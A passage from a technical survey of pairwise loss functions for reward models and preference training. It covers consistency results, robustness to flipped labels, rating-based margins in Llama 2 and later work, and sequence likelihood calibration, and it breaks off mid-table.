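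The logistic loss avoids this. The score differences that minimize it for each pair separately are log 1.22 = 0.20, log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 1.83 = 0.61. Since 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61, one set of scores can produce all three differences, and it therefore minimizes the total loss.

For the squared loss with γ = 1, the separate optima are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.294, but the first two sum to 0.3 rather than 0.294. The best compromise minimises (x − 0.1)² + (y − 0.2)² + (x + y − 0.294)², and setting the two derivatives to zero gives x = 0.098 and y = 0.198. The order is correct, but the gaps differ from the Bradley-Terry gaps. Tang and colleagues point out that the squared loss scores a response by its average win rate, up to a constant, whether or not Bradley-Terry holds.

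That result depends on every response facing the same mix of opponents. Suppose annotators compare only three of the pairs among four responses: A beats D 98.5% of the time, B beats C 88%, and C beats D 88%. Under Bradley-Terry, A is slightly better than B and would win 55% of their comparisons. The logistic loss ranks A first, but the squared and hinge losses rank B first. The squared loss puts A 0.97 above D, but it puts B 0.76 above C and C 0.76 above D, so B is 1.52 above D. The hinge loss puts A 1 above D and B 2 above D.

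### When is a pairwise loss consistent?

In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012), Gao and Zhou proved that the hinge loss fails in this way on a standard ranking problem. Each item is labeled positive or negative, and the goal is to maximize AUC, the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Their counterexample also has three items, and minimizing the hinge loss gives the lower two the same score. Uematsu and Lee had already proved the inconsistency in 2011 with a longer argument.

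Maximizing AUC is similar to learning from preferences. If each item is positive with probability q, and two items have different labels, the probability that the first is the positive one follows the Bradley-Terry model, with q / (1 − q) as each item's strength. This explains why Gao and Zhou found the logistic loss consistent. As in the example above, a single set of scores is best for every pair at once.

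They also proved that a convex loss is consistent with AUC if it is differentiable everywhere, never increases, and has a negative slope at zero. The squared hinge qualifies, and so does a hinge whose kink is replaced by a smooth curve between 1 − ω and 1 + ω, for any positive ω. In the three-response example, the squared hinge gives the same gaps as the squared loss. The smoothed hinge also breaks the tie, but only by a small margin. With ω = 0.1, it puts A 0.09 above B and B 0.93 above C. With ω = 0.01, the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.009. A trained network could easily fail to reproduce such a small difference, so the guarantee has little practical value when ω is small.

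The hinge loss does well when every item's label is certain. Gao and Zhou showed that the excess ranking error is then at most the excess hinge loss. The corresponding bound for the logistic loss is about 1.44 times the excess logistic loss. With noisy labels the logistic bound is much weaker, and an excess loss of 0.01 still allows an excess ranking error of 0.2.

Outside the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss can fail too. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) studied preferences that need not fit any set of strengths. Finding the ranking with the fewest errors is then NP-hard in general, so an efficiently minimised convex loss is unlikely to find it every time. They therefore looked at an easier case, which they called low-noise, where if the majority prefers A to B and B to C, the net preference for A over C must be at least as large as the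 other two net preferences combined. They proved that even in this case, no loss in a broad class of convex pairwise losses is always consistent.

An example from their proofs shows the problem. Of all the comparisons, 25% put A above B, 1% put B above C, 50% put A above C, and 24% put C above A; none put B above A or C above B. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only 24% of the comparisons, and every other ranking contradicts more. Minimising each loss on these data gives the following scores.

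| Loss | A minus B | B minus C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.26 | −2.47 | A, C, B |
| Hinge (γ = 1) | 1 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Squared (γ = 1) | 0.94 | −0.56 | A, C, B |

The logistic loss ranks C above B because B always loses to A while C sometimes beats A, which suggests that C is stronger, and direct comparisons between B and C are too rare to outweigh this. No Bradley-Terry strengths fit the data, because if A always beats B and B always beats C, then A should always beat C. This negative result is therefore compatible with Gao and Zhou's positive result for the logistic loss. Which result matters for a language model depends on how closely its annotators follow Bradley-Terry.

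Duchi and colleagues also tried margins that grow with the strength of the preference and proved that these fail in the low-noise case too. All comparisons in the example are equally strong, so they all receive the same margin and the scaling has no effect.

Their remedy was a linear loss, −u for each comparison, with a penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. If the penalty is the sum of the squared scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example this gives 0.51 for A, −0.24 for B and −0.27 for C, which is the right order, though B and C are close. The method also ranks the earlier three responses correctly. But it works only when net wins agree with the majority on every pair, and a response that mostly meets weak opponents can score too high. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, proposed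 combining many people's judgements on the same query before training. Language model developers seldom have the data for this, because they usually collect one label per pair.

### Random flips and the symmetry condition

The noise discussed so far comes from real disagreement, but labels can also be flipped at random. If the flip rate ε is below 50%, random flips don't harm an unrestricted model, because the majority label stays the same and minimizing any classification-calibrated loss still recovers it.

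A restricted model must share its parameters among pairs, so it has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and flips can change the terms of the trade. Manwani and Sastry gave a condition in 2013 that prevents this:

f(u) + f(−u) = K for every u, where K is a constant.

With labels flipped at rate ε, the expected loss of a pair is (1 − ε) f(u) + ε f(−u). If f(u) + f(−u) equals a constant K, this simplifies to (1 − 2ε) f(u) + εK. For ε < 1/2, the flips therefore multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the same parameters minimise it as before. This holds for any model. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry later applied the condition on f to deep networks.

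The hinge loss meets the condition only for u between −γ and γ, where (γ − u) + (γ + u) = 2γ. Outside that range the sum is γ + |u|, which grows with |u|. Three related losses meet the condition for all u. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies such losses to language models. The formulas below follow that paper, with the ramp and unhinged losses rescaled for a general γ.

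| Loss | f(u) | f(u) + f(−u) | Convex | Recovers η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−u)) | 1.39 at u = 0, 3.10 at u = 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, γ − u) | 2γ up to the margin, then γ + \|u\| | Yes | No |
| Squared | (u − γ)² | 2u² + 2γ² | Yes | Yes |
| Ramp | the hinge loss, capped at 2γ | 2γ | No | No |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(u)) | 1 | No | No |
| Unhinged | γ − u | 2γ | Yes | No |

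The ramp and sigmoid losses limit the damage from any one wrong label. The slope of the sigmoid loss is −0.007 at u = −5, compared with −0.25 at u = 0, so a mislabelled pair that the model ranks firmly against its label has almost no influence on training. But a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way has equally little influence, so training can stall at a poor solution, which convex losses avoid.

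The unhinged loss is the hinge without its flat part, which makes it the same as the linear loss of Duchi and colleagues. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) showed that it is the only convex loss, up to scaling and a constant, that meets the condition f(u) + f(−u) = K. If f is convex, then K − f(−u) is concave, so f(u) can equal it for every u only if f is a straight line.

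A symmetric loss, one for which f(u) + f(−u) is constant, cannot recover η, the probability that an annotator prefers the first response in a pair. Differentiating the condition gives f′(u) = f′(−u), so the slope of the average loss for a pair is (2η − 1) f′(u), which has the same sign for a 51% majority as for a 95% one. Recorded votes don't distinguish random flips from sincere dissent, so a loss cannot be robust to the first without also discounting the second.

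Nishimori and colleagues also state that any classification-calibrated loss will rank responses correctly if the majority preferences follow a true reward. The three-response example is a counterexample, because the hinge loss is classification-calibrated but still ties A and B. Their proof sketch applies a guarantee that holds when u can be chosen separately for each pair to differences between shared scores. The claim holds for the ramp loss in the example, where, with γ = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a total loss of 2.406, compared with 2.506 when A and B tie.

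### How flips mislead a linear model

In 2010 Long and Servedio published the best-known example of harm from random flips. It needs only a linear model and three kinds of comparison. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of accuracy and detail:

- In 25% of pairs, the preferred response is better by 1 in accuracy and equal in detail.
- In another 25%, it is better by 0.05 in accuracy and by 0.25 in detail.
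- In the remaining 50%, it is better by 0.05 in accuracy but worse by 0.05 in detail.

A model that scores by accuracy alone orders every pair correctly. The table gives the score differences each loss produces with γ = 1. The unhinged loss has no minimum on its own, so its rows use the loss plus a penalty of half the squared length of the weight vector.

| Loss | Flipped labels | Accuracy only (25%) | More accurate, more detailed (25%) | More accurate, less detailed (50%) |
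|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 20% | 1 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Logistic | 20% | 1.64 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Squared | none | 1.13 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| Squared | 20% | 0.68 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Unhinged | none | 0.29 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Unhinged | 20% | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

With clean labels, the hinge loss gives accuracy a weight of 20, just enough for the small differences to reach the margin. This puts the easy pairs in the first group at u = 20, which adds no loss. When 20% of the labels are wrong, each flipped pair in that group has a loss of 21. Lowering the weight on accuracy to 1 and raising the weight on detail to 3.8 reduces the average loss from 1.35 to 0.74, but it puts half of all pairs in the wrong order. Flips among the easiest pairs, where the model was most confident, cause this misordering.

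Long and Servedio proved that such data exist for a wide class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, at any flip rate above zero. Their example requires a classifier with no constant offset. Pairwise models never have an offset, because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of u. The result therefore applies directly to them.

With the squared loss, by contrast, flips multiply every score difference by 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, so the ranking does not change. This happens because the u² term is the same for both labels, and flips weaken only the linear term. Manwani and Sastry proved that the ranking is preserved for linear models, even though the squared loss fails the symmetry condition. Their result concerns large numbers of flips spread evenly over the data, and the squared loss is still sensitive to a single bad label. The preserved ranking can also be wrong. In the example,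 the squared loss misorders half the pairs even when every label is clean, because it penalizes large values of u in the first group.

van Rooyen and colleagues tested the theory on their own version of Long and Servedio's data, with 800 training examples and 125 repetitions. The average error of the hinge loss was zero without flips, 15% with 10% flips and 42% with 40%. The unhinged loss made no errors at any of these rates, and reached 34% only when 49% of the labels were wrong. On the standard iris dataset with 40% flips, the errors were 35% for the hinge and 13% for the unhinged loss. But on another of their four real datasets, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% with clean labels, against 5% for the hinge, and it came out ahead only at 20% flips. Its solution depends only on the average difference between the two classes, which is too crude for some data.

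### A margin out of reach

The hinge loss can gain the same tolerance from a strong enough penalty on the weights. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a support vector machine with such a penalty gives exactly the unhinged solution, because the penalty keeps every u between −1 and 1, where the hinge is a straight line and meets the symmetry condition. In the accuracy and detail example, the penalty used for the unhinged rows is already strong enough, so the hinge loss with that penalty would produce the same rows. Van Rooyen and colleagues also showed that strong penalties move the solutions for the logistic loss and other smooth convex losses towards the unhinged solution, since any smooth curve is nearly straight close to zero.

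In a linear model, a larger margin γ works like a stronger penalty, so a hinge loss is most robust to randomly flipped labels when γ is so large that no pair reaches the margin. The same setting also breaks the tie among the three responses. Adding half the sum of the squared scores to the total hinge loss gives A, B and C scores of 0.39, 0.10 and −0.49, which is the right order. But every pair then continues to affect training, and the hinge loss is no different from a linear loss.

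These results do not settle which margin a neural network needs, because most classical consistency theorems assume an unrestricted model. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue that any useful guarantee for networks requires a margin.

The symmetry argument also assumes that all pairs have the same flip rate ε. If the rate varies, each pair's loss is multiplied by its own 1 − 2ε, so pairs with many flips count for less. This does no harm if the model can give every correctly labelled pair its lowest possible loss, as the ramp loss allows once all of them are beyond the margin. Otherwise the solution shifts towards pairs with few flips, which in human comparisons are usually the easy ones. If a shared bias leads most annotators to choose the worse response in a pair, ε exceeds one half, 1 − 2ε turns negative, and a symmetric loss trains the model to rank that pair in the wrong order.

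## Margin terms in Bradley-Terry reward models, 2017 to 2026

Developers of reward models settled on the logistic loss early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They used the Bradley-Terry model but assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this amounts to a label flip rate ε of 5%. The probability of the recorded choice becomes 0.9σ(u) + 0.05, which is always above 5%, so the loss on any comparison stays below log 20 ≈ 3.0. At u = −5 the gradient is −0.11, compared with −0.99 for the plain logistic loss. Like the ramp loss, this loss limits the influence of a wrong label but is not convex. OpenAI's later work on summaries and instructions used the plain logistic loss.

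### The margin in Llama 2

Margins entered this recipe with *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's open language model of that name. Meta's annotators chose between two responses and rated the chosen one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The team collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To make use of the ratings, it subtracted a margin inside the logistic loss:

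loss = −log σ(u − γ) = log(1 + exp(γ − u)).

With a margin γ, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(u − γ), where u is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This is a smoothed hinge loss. It differs from max(0, γ − u) by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, at u = γ, where the hinge has its kink. Its gradient with respect to u is −σ(γ − u), which falls to half its maximum size at the margin and keeps shrinking beyond it, but never reaches zero. At u = 1, the gradient is −0.88 with γ = 3 and −0.27 without a margin.

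Meta tried two margin schedules. The larger set γ to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, and the smaller used a third of those values. Both resemble the cost-scaled margins of route planning, with an annotator's rating in place of a computed cost. In the test on the helpfulness model, adding a margin improved accuracy most on pairs of clearly different responses. The larger schedule helped more on those pairs but lost some accuracy on the closest ones. The gains were small, under two percentage points for every rating.

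Accuracy varied far more between ratings than between schedules. The table shows accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons that each trained reward model ranked the same way as the annotators did.

| Rating | Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | Safety model, safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
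| All | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the weakest preferences, the models agreed with the annotators only slightly more than half the time. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other less when the responses were similar. Setting γ to zero for the weakest rating therefore avoids the main weakness of a constant margin.

*Llama 2* reports that the margin also split the scores into two groups, and that the split was more pronounced with the larger margin.

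### What a margin does to the fitted log-odds

A constant margin shows why scores spread out. Take again a pair of responses on which 70% of annotators prefer A, let u be the score of A minus the score of B, and give every vote a margin of γ = 1. The average loss is

−0.7 log σ(u − 1) − 0.3 log σ(−u − 1).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 0.7σ(1 − u) = 0.3σ(1 + u), and the solution is u ≈ 1.43. Without the margin it was 0.85, the log-odds of the vote. For any γ, the best u satisfies

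η / (1 − η) = (1 + exp(u − γ)) / (1 + exp(−u − γ)).

| Share preferring A (η) | Best u, no margin | Best u, γ = 1 | Best u, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Reading these score differences as log-odds overestimates the agreement among annotators. Under Bradley-Terry, a difference of 1.43 implies an 81% majority, but the real majority is 70%. The formula still gives the true η if every vote had the same known margin. When margins vary by rating, recovering η also requires knowing how the ratings were distributed on each side.

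A margin stretches the log-odds unevenly. Near an even split, it multiplies them by about (1 + exp(γ)) / 2, which is 1.9 for γ = 1 and 10.5 for γ = 3. With a 95% majority, the factors are only 1.3 and 2.0. A large margin therefore amplifies small majorities most, and in a finite sample a small majority may only reflect who happened to vote.

Rating-based margins prevent this only if annotators rate divided pairs as close, and they may not. If 55% of people strongly prefer a short answer and 45% strongly prefer a long one, all of them may choose "significantly better". With γ = 3 for every vote, the best u is 1.55, which corresponds to an 83% majority under Bradley-Terry.

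A margin is less likely to change the order of the responses. The shifted logistic loss is convex, smooth and always decreasing, so it meets Gao and Zhou's condition for consistency, which the hinge loss fails. But on Bradley-Terry data, the score differences that minimize the loss for each pair separately are no longer additive. In the earlier example with majorities of 55%, 60% and 64.7%, a margin of 1 gives differences of 0.37, 0.73 and 1.06, but the first two sum to 1.10. No set of scores can satisfy all three, although the best compromise still ranks the responses correctly.

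The inflated differences matter in reinforcement learning, because the best policy weights the reference probability by exp(r / β), where β is the penalty weight. They don't matter when a developer only uses the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several responses, since that depends only on their order. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and β is 1. Without a margin, the trained policy would choose A over B 70% of the time, matching the vote. With γ = 1, it would choose A 81% of the time. A larger β would compensate for this pair, but not for every pair at once, because the margin stretches some differences more than others.

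### Why Llama 3 dropped it

Meta removed the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) keeps the rest of the Llama 2 objective and gives this reason for the change: "we observe diminishing improvements after data scaling". It reports no figures to support this.

One plausible explanation is that a rating provides information the model can eventually learn from the comparisons alone, by pooling similar pairs. A small dataset contains few similar pairs, so a rating is more useful there.

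Filtering the data may also have made a margin less useful. Annotators for Llama 3 again used four ratings, but Meta trained on only the top two, "significantly better" and "better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. The larger Llama 2 margin schedule would have given all the remaining pairs a margin of 2 or 3, leaving little variation for the reward model to learn from. The filter also partly replaces a rating-based margin, since it gives the weakest preferences no influence.

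Meta also changed its training method for Llama 3. It used the reward model mainly to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses, and trained the policy with DPO instead of reinforcement learning on the scores. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so spreading them further apart would not have helped. The removal of the margin term is evidence that a margin added little in one large, filtered pipeline, but it is weaker evidence about small datasets or data that include close pairs.

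### Multiplying the loss instead of shifting it

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed using the same ratings as weights. Their annotators rated a preference as slight, clear or strong, recorded as m = 1, 2 or 3, and the scaled Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −m log σ(u).

A pair with m = 3 has the same effect as three copies of that pair. Wang and colleagues still call m a "margin term" here, although it weights the pair rather than setting a score difference that the model should reach.

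If every vote on a pair has the same m, the weight cancels and the best u remains the log-odds, so scaling avoids the distortion that a margin causes. The result changes when votes differ in strength. Suppose 40% of annotators find A much better and 60% find B slightly better, with weights of 3 and 1. The weighted votes are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B, so the best u is log 2 ≈ 0.69 in favour of A. If 3 and 1 are used as margins instead, B wins with a best u of −0.40, almost the same value as under the plain logistic loss.

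Near u = 0, a margin can at most double the gradient of a vote, from 0.5 to 1. With γ as the margin, a vote with γ = 3 counts only 1.3 times as much there as one with γ = 1, whereas scaling by γ makes it count three times as much. A developer may want a minority with strong views to outvote a majority with weak ones, but scaling allows this far more readily than a margin does.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses at several score differences:

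| Score difference (u) | Rating (m) | Plain logistic | With margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

They object to the margin loss of 2.13 in the fourth row, where the model already orders the pair correctly, and suggest that such a high loss could drive training away from correct predictions. The loss cannot do this on that pair alone, because its gradient with respect to u is −0.88, so a gradient descent step raises u further. It could do harm only through shared parameters, if widening the gap on this pair makes the model misorder others.

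They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 comparisons and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. Some runs started from the language model and others from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
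| Language model | Plain logistic | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | With margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model | Plain logistic | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness model | With margin | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness model | Scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Scaling scored 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the margin from both starting points. Only scaling improved on the helpfulness model alone, which scored 93.0. The scores are somewhat optimistic for every loss, because Wang and colleagues evaluated four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench and reported the highest score. When they used the same three losses for DPO, the differences between them on two of three benchmarks were smaller than the reported uncertainty.

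Scaling had a weaker lead in a later comparison. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller language models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench, the latter of which Wang and colleagues had used. Scaling beat the margin in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and lost in the other five. It won in five of six on RewardBench but only two of six on RM-Bench.

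### Does scaling resist annotation errors?

Wang and colleagues also argue that scaling should make a reward model more robust to annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones and scaling gives slight preferences less weight. The first premise fits the accuracy figures for Llama 2 and the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people more often stood by the choices they had called "much better".

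To test the conclusion, suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of slight preferences (m = 1), of which 20% have flipped labels, and strong preferences (m = 3), of which 5% do. The table shows what share of the summed gradient magnitudes comes from flipped labels. In the second row, the model orders every pair correctly, with a reward difference of 1 for slight preferences and 3 for strong ones.

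| Stage of training | Plain logistic | With margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All score differences are 0 | 12.5% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Correct differences of 1 and 3 | 43% | 21% | 45% |

At the start, scaling reduces the influence of flipped labels, as expected from the error rates. This advantage later disappears because correctly labelled strong pairs by then contribute almost nothing to the plain and scaled losses, while the few flipped strong pairs have a large gradient, which scaling triples. The margin loss keeps the correct strong pairs active until they exceed γ, so they continue to counteract the errors. These are snapshots at identical scores, and each loss would move the scores differently from there. They still show that the argument from error rates is incomplete, because a pair's influence depends on its current u as well as its weight.

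If flipped labels are equally common at every preference strength, weighting by m gives no protection against them, even at the start. It also does harm when an annotator strongly prefers one response but clicks the other. At u = −3, a flipped strong rating has a gradient of −2.86 under weighting, compared with about −1 under the margin loss.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues removed much of the noise before training. They kept only the three closest judgements per pair and discarded tasks on which even those three differed widely, as was also done for the later HelpSteer3-Preference. Here, this removed 10% of the tasks. They also dropped the 22% whose average judgement rounded to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.878 after these steps.

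They relaxed this filtering only for the scaled loss. Starting from the helpfulness model, its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the tasks with widely spread judgements, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the judgements instead of the closest three. The total fall of 1.4 points is twice the scaled loss's lead over the margin loss on filtered data. The scores for the other two losses might have fallen by more or less.

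### Margins that adapt to each pair

Both methods depend on ratings, which cost money and may mean different things to different annotators. For the same pair, one annotator might choose "slightly better" and another "better". A few researchers have therefore tried to derive each pair's margin from other information.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human ratings, and reports better accuracy and downstream results. If the margin rises with the model's confidence in the recorded order, it could either reduce or increase the effect of noisy labels. A flipped label that the model already contradicts will get a small margin and have less influence, but one that the model has learned with confidence will get a large margin, which reinforces the mistake.

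*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, from 2025, still derives its margins from human judgments, but annotators only choose which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. The method infers a margin for each pair from these choices and applies it in DPO. This avoids the problem of annotators using a rating scale differently, because someone who calls everything "much better" can still say which difference is larger. It also adds a second kind of label that can be wrong, but confusing two preferences of similar strength should do little harm because their margins should be similar.

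### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues criticize both margins and weights as ad hoc. Neither comes from a model of how people assign ratings, and a developer has to choose the numbers by hand and choose again whenever the scale changes. They make the same criticism of a third method, soft labels, which treats a rating as a vote share, so "significantly better" might become 95% and "negligibly better" 65%.

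The Llama 2 loss does not correspond to a probability model of the ratings. If σ(u − γ), where u is the reward difference and γ is the margin, were the probability of each rating, the values for all the ratings would sum to at most 1. But at u = 5, margins of 3, 2 and 1 give 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, which sum to 2.8.

A single constant margin can be interpreted as allowing for ties. In this model, A wins with probability σ(u − γ), B wins with probability σ(−u − γ), and the remainder is the probability of a tie. With γ = 1 and equal scores, each response wins 27% of the time and 46% of judgements are ties. The shifted logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of this model on data without ties. A developer who deletes ties and then trains with a margin therefore fits a model that assigns ties a high probability when scores are close, and training can lower that probability only by moving the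 scores further apart.

Ordinal regression, an older statistical method for ordered categories, extends this idea to the whole scale. Afsharrad and colleagues divide the range of possible score differences with thresholds and learn the thresholds together with the reward model. A seven-level scale with three strengths in each direction and a tie in the middle has thresholds t₁, t₂ and t₃ and their negatives. The probability that an annotator prefers A with strength k or more is σ(u − tₖ).

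Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the score difference u is 2. The model then gives probabilities of about 27% for "much better" for A, 35% for "better", 20% for "slightly better", 11% for a tie, and 8% for some preference for B.

For the top rating, the negative log-likelihood is −log σ(u − t₃). This is exactly the Llama 2 loss with γ = t₃, except that training determines t₃. Lower ratings also have an upper limit. The gradient for "slightly better" is

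1 − σ(t₁ − u) − σ(t₂ − u),

which is zero at u = 1, halfway between the two thresholds. At u = 3 it is +0.74, so training pushes the scores back together, as the squared loss does. Unlike the squared loss, the gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which limits the effect of any one wrong rating.

Learning the thresholds still requires choosing a penalty weight by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if a model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always reduces the loss, so without a constraint both would grow forever. They therefore penalise the squared thresholds, and the best weight for this penalty varied by model and dataset.

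They tested three versions. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds in both directions, while the asymmetric version learns each side separately. The all-threshold version, which comes from earlier work on large-margin methods, drops the probability model and adds a penalty for every threshold that u is on the wrong side of. That penalty could be a hinge, but the experiments used a logistic one. The language models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging the published scores over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

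| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best score, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, all thresholds | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric version has the best average on both benchmarks, but it leads the margin by only one point on RM-Bench. The other two ordinal versions do no better than the margin, so learning thresholds is not enough by itself to beat it. All runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of a small gap is luck. In Afsharrad and colleagues' noise experiments, the RewardBench score was 80.8% when 75% of the ratings were shifted by one level and 84.6% when all of them were. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few points may just be variation between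 runs.

On RewardBench, the symmetric model misordered 282 pairs and a plain logistic model misordered 433. Afsharrad and colleagues call the score difference on a misordered pair its "error margin", a third meaning of "margin", and found that it averaged 0.50 for the symmetric model and 3.83 for the logistic one. Much of this 87% reduction may come from the smaller scale of the symmetric model's scores, which the threshold penalty keeps small while the logistic loss lets scores grow. Dividing all the logistic scores by seven would shrink the average error by 86% without changing any ranking, so the drop in the number of errors is more convincing evidence of improvement.

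The ordinal model also predicted ratings better, as its loss trains it to do. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds after training for the older losses, and the best of these, the margin loss, reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Thresholds fitted after training therefore recovered preference strength less well than thresholds learned during it. However, the ordinal model predicted 60.2% of ratings exactly on its own training data, so it had partly memorised them.

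The symmetric model tolerated small rating errors better than random ones. Moving every rating up or down by one level left the RewardBench score at 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean data. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it cannot reverse a preference. Replacing half of the ratings with random ones reverses about 21% of the preferences, since three of the seven possible ratings favour the other response, and the score fell to 75.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues ran these tests only on the symmetric model, so the results don't show whether the score would have fallen further with a fixed margin.

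## The hinge loss of sequence likelihood calibration, 2022 to 2023

A reward model has to learn to score text, but a language model already gives any text a score, its probability of producing that text. In 2022, two research groups applied hinge losses directly to these probabilities, at first for summarization and without human comparisons. A year later, shortly before DPO appeared, a Google team added human preferences, which gave them a way to align language models without reinforcement learning. The experiments used models of at most 11 billion parameters and mostly compared the results with the summarization systems of that time.

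### Probability and quality

Summarization models learn from documents that each come with a single reference summary. Training raises the probability of the reference but never compares two other summaries of the same document. The model needs such comparisons when it writes, because the usual method, beam search, keeps several candidates and returns the most probable one. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared the best and worst summaries that the model BART generated for each news article, as measured by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.80% of the time. Widening the search from 4 candidates to 100 therefore lowered its ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words, from 44.29 to 42.79.

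Their remedy was to sort a model's candidates from best to worst and apply a hinge loss to every pair. If candidate i ranks above candidate j, the loss is

max(0, (j − i)γ − f(i) + f(j)),

where f is the log-probability of the summary divided by a power of its length. The best candidate must beat the second by γ and the fifth by 4γ, so the margin grows with the difference in rank. A model trained on this loss alone could rank summaries but no longer write them. Liu and colleagues therefore added the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reference. The resulting model ordered 79.63% of the pairs correctly, and its ROUGE-1 score rose from 47.78 to 48.23 as the number of candidates went from 4 to 100.

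Ranking candidates also kept some noise in the training texts out of the generated summaries. In the test data, 331 of 11,490 reference summaries contained the phrase "click here", a leftover from web pages. BART reproduced the phrase in 96 summaries, but BRIO never did, probably because candidates containing it seldom scored well. The rankings still depended on one reference per article, which is a weak guide when many good summaries exist. *BRIDO* (2025) kept the loss but ranked candidates by their similarity to one another, to try to reduce invented content.

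### Four calibration losses

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, described the same mismatch as a lack of calibration and called their method sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC. This use of "calibration" is unrelated to classification-calibrated losses. SLiC generates candidates from a fine-tuned model and measures how similar each one is to the reference, using the model's internal representations of the two texts. It then continues training with a loss that encourages the model to assign higher probability to candidates that are more similar to the reference.

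The table compares four such losses. Here y⁺ is the candidate more similar to the reference, y⁻ the less similar one, and s the similarity. The last column shows the relative gain in ROUGE over the fine-tuned model, averaged over four summarization datasets.

| Loss | What it computes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
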